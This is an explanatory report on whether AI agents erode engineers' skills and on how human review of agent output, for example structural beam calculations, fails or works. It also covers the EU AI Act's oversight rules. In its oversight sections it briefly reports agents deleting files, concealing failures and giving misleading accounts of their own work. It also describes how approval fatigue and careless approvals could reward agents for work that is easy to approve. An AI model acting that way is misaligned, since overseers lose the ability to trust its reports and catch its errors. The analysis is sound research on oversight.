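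An engineer who skims an agent's results because the agent is usually right is putting in less effort but still has the skill to do the calculation properly without the agent.

An engineer can also be very good at designing beams and still not know how an AI agent modelled a particular floor, though a few hours studying the input file would be enough to find out. Software researchers call this missing understanding cognitive debt or comprehension debt, because somebody has to acquire it later.

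These problems can occur together, and any of them can let an error through, but they need different responses. Telling people to pay attention may help when they are making too little effort, but it doesn't help someone who never learned what to look for.

### What a study has to measure

Fan defines K₀ as what a person can do without the tool at the start, K₁ as what the same person can do without it after a period of use, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ as the change. The quality of the work produced with the tool is a separate quantity, and it can rise while K falls. To attribute the change to the AI, a researcher also needs ΔK for similar people who worked without it. The effect of the AI is ΔK for the people who used it minus ΔK for those who didn't.

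Suppose junior engineers who use an agent for a year go from 40 to 55 on an unaided test, while similar juniors without one go from 40 to 70. Both groups improved, but using the agent reduced the first group's gain by 15 points, which a study without a comparison group would miss. Now suppose experienced engineers with an agent slip from 80 to 72, while their colleagues without one slip from 80 to 79. Here existing skills have decayed, and the agent accounts for 7 of the 8 points lost.

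Random assignment makes the two groups equal on average at the start, so researchers need to compare only K₁. A good test comes after a delay and includes unfamiliar problems, since people can often repeat what they did an hour ago without having learned it. It is also difficult to keep people from using the tool. In the first pilot of a trial with programmers, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway.

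### A trial with 52 programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, eventually solved that problem by recording screens. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, who wrote Python code every week. Over half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

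Everyone had 35 minutes to do two small tasks with Trio and could use written instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find faults, read code and explain concepts.

Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the trial, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The widely quoted "17%" is the difference between these scores in percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. By either measure, the AI group earned about a quarter fewer marks. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an hour's work, and chance alone would produce a gap that size in about one in a hundred trials.

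The AI group saved little time in exchange, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which matter most for supervising AI. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to work out each one. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI, and many of the extra errors involved the concepts in the quiz. This explanation comes from watching the recordings afterwards, so it is plausible but untested.

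The recordings also showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
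| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people who asked for explanations or concepts did about as well as those with no AI, or better. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code had the lowest scores and were the slowest. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. Curious or able people may both ask better questions and do better in quizzes, so the table can't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

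The trial has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show how large the gap would have been a month later. It also didn't test help from a human colleague, and a junior who gets the answer from a senior engineer may learn as little as one who gets it from AI. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, which demand less of the user than a chat assistant does, but they didn't test this.

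### Trials that found gains

Other trials have found effects in both directions. Fan describes one in which about a thousand high-school students used a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on a later exam without the tutor they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Here too, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when it was taken away.

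*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, whose work is closer to engineering because they too produce technical documents for which they are accountable. When the lawyers later worked without AI, the seniors who had used it outperformed the comparison group. The juniors showed no average gain, but more of them scored either poorly or well. The researchers suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If graduate engineers divide in the same way, a firm that looks only at average performance would miss the ones who have stopped learning.

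A small study in medicine also had a favourable result. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, and reported that training with AI improved the quality of the trainees' later examinations. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result fits the idea that a tool can teach people what to look for.

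### Years of practice among competitive programmers

Trials that last an hour or even three months can't show what happens over a career. Yao's own eight-year study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how users practised. Someone who copies solutions from an assistant should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users whose practice showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear association among users who had reached one of two elite contests.

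The relationship was reversed at one of those contests, a supervised university team competition that bans AI. Among people who had started in the AI era, teams scored higher if their members' practice had moved further towards the AI pattern. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so let through people who use it to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising.

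The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A programmer who has improved without AI also solves more problems at the first attempt. The shift towards the AI pattern doesn't closely match the timing of the release of either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT, and the elite result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Codeforces ratings may also reflect outside help, because nobody supervises the contests. Still, a 6% loss is modest and suggests that the average harm among committed learners may be much smaller than the quiz scores imply.

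### Understanding code that an AI wrote

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well people understand a particular program. The 35 participants were students, academics and developers. Each wrote one small program by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked the participants to find them without help.

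Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they wrote themselves, 80% in code they produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for experience and other differences, the researchers estimated that participants took 32.5 seconds per fault in self-written code, 41.6 in AI-assisted code and 87.2 in unseen code.

The same people did all three tasks in one session. Their general ability was the same throughout and only their knowledge of each program differed, so this isn't deskilling. Part of the difference was memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own programs, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted ones.

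On these small tasks, the AI cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15 and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults. But participants missed one fault in five after using the AI, compared with about one in nine without it. The AI-assisted programs had all passed the researchers' tests before anyone planted a fault, so passing the tests didn't mean that the author understood the program.

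People who use an agent probably learn less about their own work than people who use a chat assistant. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. An engineer of record who receives an agent's finished calculations is in an even weaker position, closer to that of the participants reading code they had not seen before.

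Many such gaps seem likely to add up to a lost skill if an engineer never goes back to close them, but an experiment with one session can't show this.

### Whether experts lose what they know

Skills decay only if people practise them less, and programmers report doing so when they use AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how far 26 statements applied to them when programming with and without AI. They analysed 48 responses, 33 of them from software engineers. The rating for breaking a large problem into smaller parts fell from 4.23 without AI to 3.67 with it. The rating for using a debugger to step through code one line at a time fell from 3.92 to 2.69. Respondents also said that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI.

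However, they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, so they seem to have changed how they debug rather than stopped debugging. The differences were larger among people with at least five years of experience, who have more old habits to lose. These results are self-reports from volunteers whom the researchers recruited largely online. They show that people think they practise some skills less, but the researchers did not test whether people had become worse at them.

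The best-known measurement of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the centres used the software on some dates and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

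The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it in the three months afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

The study has no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took on more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate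 of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might find less. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the workload problem and add that detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

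A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but their apparent lasting gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

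Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall was temporary, which would mean it came more from lower effort or altered habits than from lost skill. But their trial can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also had no comparison group, and by leaving out the smallest polyps it may have missed the growths that inattentive doctors overlook first. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reasonably treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

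Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. The researchers concluded that these mental skills may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. The sample was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so some of the weaknesses may have existed before then.

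### From programmers and doctors to structural engineers

None of these studies tested civil, structural, mechanical or electrical engineers, so their results apply only to the extent that engineers learn and forget skills in the same way as the people studied.

Learning from one's own mistakes probably carries over best to structural engineering. A programmer who misuses a library gets an error message within seconds. A junior engineer who clamps the ends of a beam by mistake gets no such message, and usually learns of the error when a senior colleague comments on the calculations. If an agent makes the mistake instead, the colleague comments on the agent's work, and the junior may never have to work out what was wrong. Structural engineering could therefore lose more of its training to AI than programming does, because junior engineers have fewer other ways to discover their errors.

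The effect sizes can't be applied to graduate engineers' training, because an hour with an unfamiliar library is very different from the roughly four years of experience a US graduate needs for a licence. Early gaps could grow over those years, but graduates also have plenty of time to close them.

Colonoscopy is a weaker guide to engineering because it depends on spotting something on a moving image, while a reviewing engineer can stop, look up a formula and return the next day. Pilots who lose track of the aircraft's position are perhaps closer to an engineer who no longer follows how a load travels down through a building. Both can still operate their tools but no longer understand the overall situation.

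A direct study would be easy to design. A large firm could give its graduates a short test without software, assign AI tools to half the teams at random, and repeat the test with new problems after a year. Until someone does this in enough places, Fan's caution applies: the evidence doesn't show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

### The case for letting skills go

Engineers have given up many skills without harm. They once multiplied with slide rules, drew every sheet by hand and analysed building frames by moment distribution, a method that spreads the forces from joint to joint over many rounds of arithmetic. Computers now do this work, and engineers can analyse structures that their predecessors could only approximate.

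People worried about calculators too. In 2003 the education researcher Aimee Ellington combined the results of 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics. She found that using calculators didn't hinder the development of pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils were tested without them.

Supporters of AI can also object to how researchers measure deskilling. If the tool is always available, testing engineers without it measures a situation that rarely arises. They can argue that the public cares whether the engineer and the tool together produce a safe building, and that engineers who spend less time on routine calculations can compare more designs or visit the site.

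Directing AI also takes skill. The user must turn a vague brief into precise instructions, decide which loads and limits apply, divide the work into steps that can be checked, and know which results to distrust. Some evidence suggests that using AI this way builds ability. Yao cites a study of a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant still dealt with customers faster than before they had it, even when it broke down. He also cites chess research in which training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

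This is a strong case, and it shows that losing a skill isn't always bad. But calculators and computer-aided design left the engineer to decide what to calculate, whereas an agent can also choose the formula, the support conditions and the limits. Fan makes a similar point about education, which coped with earlier machines by moving students on to harder thinking that the machines couldn't do. In a set of 574,740 student conversations with AI, students most often delegated creating and analysing.

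The argument about availability also does not cover cases where the tool is present but wrong, which is exactly when a reviewer needs unaided judgement. Some old skills may also be needed for directing AI. Mali and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether this is true of breaking a problem into parts, which their respondents do less.

### Which lost skills are needed to notice an error

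Engineers can better decide which skills to keep by asking which ones they need to notice that an output is wrong. The clinic's floor beam is again an example. It spans 10 metres, carries 12 kilonewtons per metre and has ends that are free to rotate. An agent looking for the lightest section picks a steel beam about 300 millimetres deep that is strong enough. The finite element program gives the sag at midspan as 2.6 inches, but the agent's script puts the number in a column headed "mm", so the table shows a sag of 2.6 millimetres. A common US limit is the span divided by 240, which is 42 millimetres here, so the beam passes.

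The engineer can check this with a standard formula for the sag of such a beam:

δ = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

Here w is the load, L the span, E the stiffness of steel (200 × 10⁹ newtons per square metre) and I a property of the beam's cross-section, in this case 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ m⁴. So

δ = (5 × 12,000 × 10⁴) / (384 × 200 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.065 metres

The true sag is 65 millimetres, which is 25 times the figure in the table and well over the limit. The floor wouldn't collapse, but it would sag visibly and might crack the partitions and ceilings attached to it.

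The engineer needs to remember very little of this. The formula is in any handbook, and a calculator or a second program can do the arithmetic. Software that keeps track of units would have prevented this mistake. But the engineer does need a reason to check, and that comes from knowing that a shallow steel beam spanning 10 metres sags by centimetres. Someone without that sense of scale would take 2.6 millimetres for a good result.

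An error in the supports is harder to notice. If the agent had clamped the beam's ends in the model, the program would have given a sag of 13 millimetres, one-fifth of the true value, which would also pass and wouldn't look absurd. An engineer who copied the agent's assumption into the handbook formula for a clamped beam would get 13 millimetres again and feel reassured. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have to look at the drawing and know that a simple bolted connection lets the end of a beam rotate.

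By this test, engineers can safely lose the ability to draw by hand, do long arithmetic or remember a program's exact commands. Shen and Tamkin applied similar reasoning when they left code writing out of their quiz, because people can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. Engineers need to keep a sense of scale, an understanding of how loads travel through a structure, and the knowledge of which assumptions a result depends on.

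Engineers may learn the skills they still need by doing routine work that an agent can now do, so handing over that work could stop those skills from forming. Someone who has calculated how far two hundred beams sag knows roughly what to expect of the next one, and most of those calculations were routine. The programmers' trial gives some support to this worry, since the people who struggled through their own errors were better at finding faults afterwards. Participants who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those with no AI, but they too wrote their own code and fixed their own mistakes. Graduates may be able to learn the same judgement from far fewer examples if they predict each answer before looking at the agent's. Engineers used to do hundreds of such calculations during the years of experience that US licensing requires, but a graduate who works with an agent can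 now complete those years after doing hardly any.

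## Human oversight: when a reviewer can catch an AI system's errors

An engineer who has kept all their skills can still approve a bad design. The clinic's engineer of record may know roughly how far a 10-metre steel beam should sag and still approve the agent's incorrect table late on a Friday because the previous forty were fine. Adding a reviewer is much easier than arranging the work so that the reviewer notices a wrong number and can act on it.

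### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The person must have causal power, meaning that some action open to them would prevent the harm. They need epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to see the danger and choose that action. They need self-control to stay attentive, decide and follow through. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

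An engineer's epistemic access includes both information and the knowledge to judge it. The clinic's engineer may have the knowledge but see only the agent's table of passing beams, not the input file behind it. Giving the engineer everything doesn't solve this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what an agent generates as it runs: reasoning text, tool calls, the settings it passes to each tool, revised plans and exchanges with other modules. This material is long, arrives fast and can change or disappear. The engineer needs the few assumptions on which the result depends, preferably from the solver's own files, since agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

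To judge those assumptions, a reviewer needs the sense of scale that engineers build through practice. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, in their view, it only makes a person more likely to meet the four conditions, but they list expertise and training among the things that help.

Time and attention are separate problems. The engineer with one day for a 400-page package lacks time, while an engineer with a week of nearly identical beam tables will struggle to stay alert even with enough time. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles, so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing such jobs, recommends stimulating tasks and some autonomy for the overseer.

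The engineer of record has real power, because the drawings can't go out without the seal. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an unattractive option from a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Refusing to seal the drawings two days before a deadline is unattractive but would still prevent the harm, whereas commenting on a design that the agent has already sent to the steel fabricator may not. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns participants' perceptions, not how many errors they caught, but it suggests that power and knowledge are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

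Oversight depends on the reviewer's motive to catch errors, which engineering rules mostly take for granted. An engineer who won a job with a low fee because the AI agent is fast must also decide whether the agent's work is good enough, and rejecting it costs the firm money. Accountability can strengthen or weaken the motive. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let doubtful output through to avoid writing one.

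Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This makes Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone more precise, because a signer who lacks the information or the power to prevent a failure can be accountable for it without being morally responsible.

The definition is nearly circular, though. It requires "sufficient" knowledge, and knowledge is sufficient if it lets the person spot the danger and avert it. Sterz and colleagues reasonably defend the vagueness because different settings need different amounts of each condition. Still, it means a firm can use the four conditions to find out what a reviewer lacks but not to prove that a review is good enough.

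### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, X-rays of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. With a correct suggestion, inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly and very experienced ones about 82%. With a wrong suggestion, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. An engineer has an advantage that these radiologists lacked, because a beam can be recalculated with a formula, but this catches errors only if the engineer chooses to do the calculation.

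In software, one unchecked suggestion can cause errors in later steps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal for code review by several agents, describes how this could happen in its own system. An agent links a small change in a program's appearance to an unrelated fault report, and the developer approves the link without checking it. Another agent then summarises the change using the wrong report, and a third picks reviewers with the wrong expertise. The proposal also cites a study in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but eventually kept only 52% of them.

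Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not depend on special trust in machines. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to end up near it, and a colleague's figure would have much the same effect. Sterz and colleagues explain that an anchor makes people notice the information that fits it. An engineer who has already read "2.6 mm" in the sag column is likely to look for reasons why the beam is stiff. If the engineer had first guessed "a few centimetres", the same number would have looked wrong.

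An agent can also mislead a reviewer by leaving something out, in which case the output contains no suspect number for the reviewer to question. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI systems that omit a hazard they would otherwise report because their instructions direct them to a narrower task. An agent told to check the strength of the clinic's floor may do so correctly and never mention that the floor will bounce.

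Reviewers also lose track of what a system is doing, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught 82% of those faults when the system's reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. They did much better when watching the engines was their only task. They seem to have learned from the system's steady performance to look elsewhere, which was sensible most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers took similar shortcuts with coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The clinic's engineer would make the same mistake by approving a plan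 that includes "beams free to rotate at the supports" without checking whether the file matches it.

Repeated requests for permission can also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of the permission requests they received. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Another Anthropic analysis that year found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking each step to monitoring the work as a whole and intervening, which may be a better use of attention. The data don't show whether they intervened at the right moments.

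All these failures get worse as volume rises. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents produce more than people can review "oversight saturation", and warns that this can happen long before any visible failure. A firm that has reached this point would still have a complete set of approvals.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate industrial plants and other systems because they consider the operator unreliable, yet leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. The operator's job becomes mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran the plant expertly may be out of practice when a failure occurs. Even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display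 for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. And if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person can, no person can check in real time that it decided correctly. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents. Theirs is a position paper without an experiment of its own, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

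1. Agents make costly mistakes that people can't reliably catch by testing them before release or by reading only their final output.
2. People must therefore supervise agents while they run, which takes awareness of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and skill in the task.
3. Today's agents produce more than people can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention.
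4. Extended use of automation weakens awareness, judgement and skill.
5. Overseeing an agent is extended use of automation, so it weakens the very abilities that oversight requires.
6. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, so careless approvals can reward agents for work that is easy to approve.

They conclude that current ways of building and deploying agents damage human oversight, and that developers should give overseers' needs as much importance as agents' capability.

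The evidence behind these steps is uneven. Incidents and tests show that agents make damaging mistakes, including deleting files and concealing failures. The claim that testing can't catch these mistakes in advance is an inference from how agents work, since nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible system might take. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that people can't keep up largely on interviews and users' own accounts, and Anthropic's approval figures are consistent with it. Researchers have measured the loss of skill through automation, but with mixed results, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. Mitchell and colleagues also cite, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding is only weak evidence about an engineer's ability to find a wrong support condition.

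The most important step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument, from using automation to overseeing it, is an inference. They cite no study that tested the same people's ability to find errors before and after months of supervising agents. Senior engineers are an obvious counterexample, since they spend years checking juniors' work and the profession regards this as experience rather than damage. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that these engineers learned to do the work before they checked it, that a junior can explain a choice, and that juniors work at a pace a senior can follow. Those are good answers, but they support only the narrower claim that passive oversight of too much material harms the people doing it. Recalculating three of the agent's beams by hand still gives an engineer practice that only clicking "approve" does not.

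The feedback loop between careless approvals and training is also an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They support it with findings that people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them too readily. The loop can only occur if companies treat approval as a sign of success without checking it against an independent measure of quality.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss three objections, one of which is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that search engines give people something to evaluate, whereas agents take actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The objection has some support, because experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervise.

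Mitchell and colleagues agree only in part with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They point out that an explanation can be wrong or can itself anchor the reviewer's judgment, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

The last objection is that AI developers will make agents so reliable and well-behaved that nobody needs to watch them closely. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that some failures are unavoidable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs, and that ratings from tired users are a poor basis for training. This reply works against the claim that agents will become perfect. But an imperfect tool can still make the issued work safer if it makes so few errors that fewer get through than before, even with weaker checking.

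### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose that a share e of a firm's calculations are wrong in draft, and that reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones. The share of all calculations that are still wrong when the firm issues them is:

escaped errors = e × (1 − d)

The figures below are invented. They compare a junior engineer's drafts with those of an AI agent that makes far fewer mistakes.

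| Who drafts, and how well reviewers check | Wrong in draft (e) | Caught in review (d) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer, careful review | 10% | 70% | 3.0% |
| AI agent, careless review | 4% | 20% | 3.2% |
| AI agent, break-even | 4% | 25% | 3.0% |
| AI agent, review as careful as before | 4% | 70% | 1.2% |

Setting 4% × (1 − d) equal to 3% gives a break-even detection rate of d = 25%. The issued work can be slightly worse with the agent, even though the agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the junior, but only if reviewers go from catching 70% of the errors to catching fewer than 25%. If their detection rate falls only a little, the public is better off with the agent.

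This makes the contrary case strong. If the agent's error rate fell below 3%, its drafts would contain fewer errors than the old process produced, even without review. Review can also do harm, because people sometimes overrule a correct result. For example, an agent might get 10 of 1,000 calculations wrong, and reviewers might catch two of those errors. If the reviewers also made more than two of the 990 correct calculations wrong, or about one in 500, the firm would issue better work without their review. They could then spend their time on the few assumptions that matter most.

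People look less carefully when errors are rare, but they can still miss fewer errors in total. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a search task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. At those rates, they would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images in the first case and 3 in the second, because there are far fewer targets to miss.

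However, the argument depends on knowing e, which nobody seems to have published for AI-written structural calculations. The figures for software are not low. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests, and another, of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public projects, in which 12.1% contained at least one detectable weakness. The gap between these figures shows how much e depends on the task and on what counts as an error, and both figures will become outdated as the models change.

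Oertel and colleagues measured detection rates of 67% to 80% for code the participants hadn't written by hand, which gives a rough idea of d. Everyday rates are probably lower, because the participants knew there was something to find and a reviewer doing routine work doesn't.

The number of escaped errors also depends on how much work the firm issues. A firm that issues 1,000 calculations a year with an escaped-error rate of 3.0% lets 30 errors through. If the agent allows it to issue 3,000, the careless review in the table lets 96 through. To hold the number at 30, the reviewers would have to catch 75% of the agent's errors, a higher rate than they managed with the junior's, while checking three times as much work. This applies only to work that leaves the office, so an agent that tries 5,000 layouts for one clinic adds only the one layout that the firm issues.

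A single percentage also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Suppose the junior's 100 errors in 1,000 calculations consist of 90 minor ones and 10 serious ones. A review that catches 70% of each kind misses 27 minor and 3 serious errors. The agent makes only 40 errors, but 10 of them are also serious. The reviewers catch half of its minor errors but only one of the serious ones, because those look plausible. They therefore miss 15 minor and 9 serious errors. The total missed has dropped from 30 to 24, but the number of serious errors missed has tripled. If one serious error does as much harm as a hundred minor ones, the total harm has almost tripled.

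These numbers are made up, but the mechanism is realistic. A misaligned dimension is easy to see on a drawing, but a beam end wrongly modelled as clamped produces results that look plausible. An agent with a wrong default could also repeat the same mistake in every building its users design that year, whereas a tired junior engineer makes it in one. A firm that wants to check less therefore needs a low rate of serious errors in particular, measured on its own kind of work and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

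### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market) must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. Article 12 requires providers to build in automatic logging of events.

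Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns companies that they need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, because an organisational chart won't prove that they have met these duties.

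These articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The largest gap is motive, which the text barely addresses, although the Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. That omission is serious in structural work, because the clamped beam end is an input. A duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little, since knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

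The Act applies to engineering in two ways. One covers products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require a safety assessment by an outside body or an equivalent check. A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger people. Software that times a lift's doors for efficiency can qualify because a malfunction could injure a passenger.

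The other route covers safety components in the operation of road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines limit this to operators that the authorities have designated as critical entities, so the same system falls outside the rules when any other operator uses it. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges is high-risk, because if it fails, people may be on the bridge when it collapses. A system that predicts when infrastructure needs maintenance is not high-risk if it is only one of several precautions.

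Some of these distinctions are hard to follow. Under the draft, a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then merely enriches the operator's decision. This reasoning depends on the operator's check working. Automation bias is a particular danger with systems that only advise, as Article 14 recognises, yet under the draft a human check can be the reason no oversight duty applies.

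Most of the AI use that concerns the clinic's engineer falls outside both routes. Buildings are not on the Act's list of products, and an agent that sizes beams is neither part of the finished building nor involved in running infrastructure. Even an agent that helps design a lift's brake is a design tool, not a component of the lift. The high-risk rules mainly govern AI inside the things engineers make and operate. They leave the checking of AI-produced designs to professional rules and building control.

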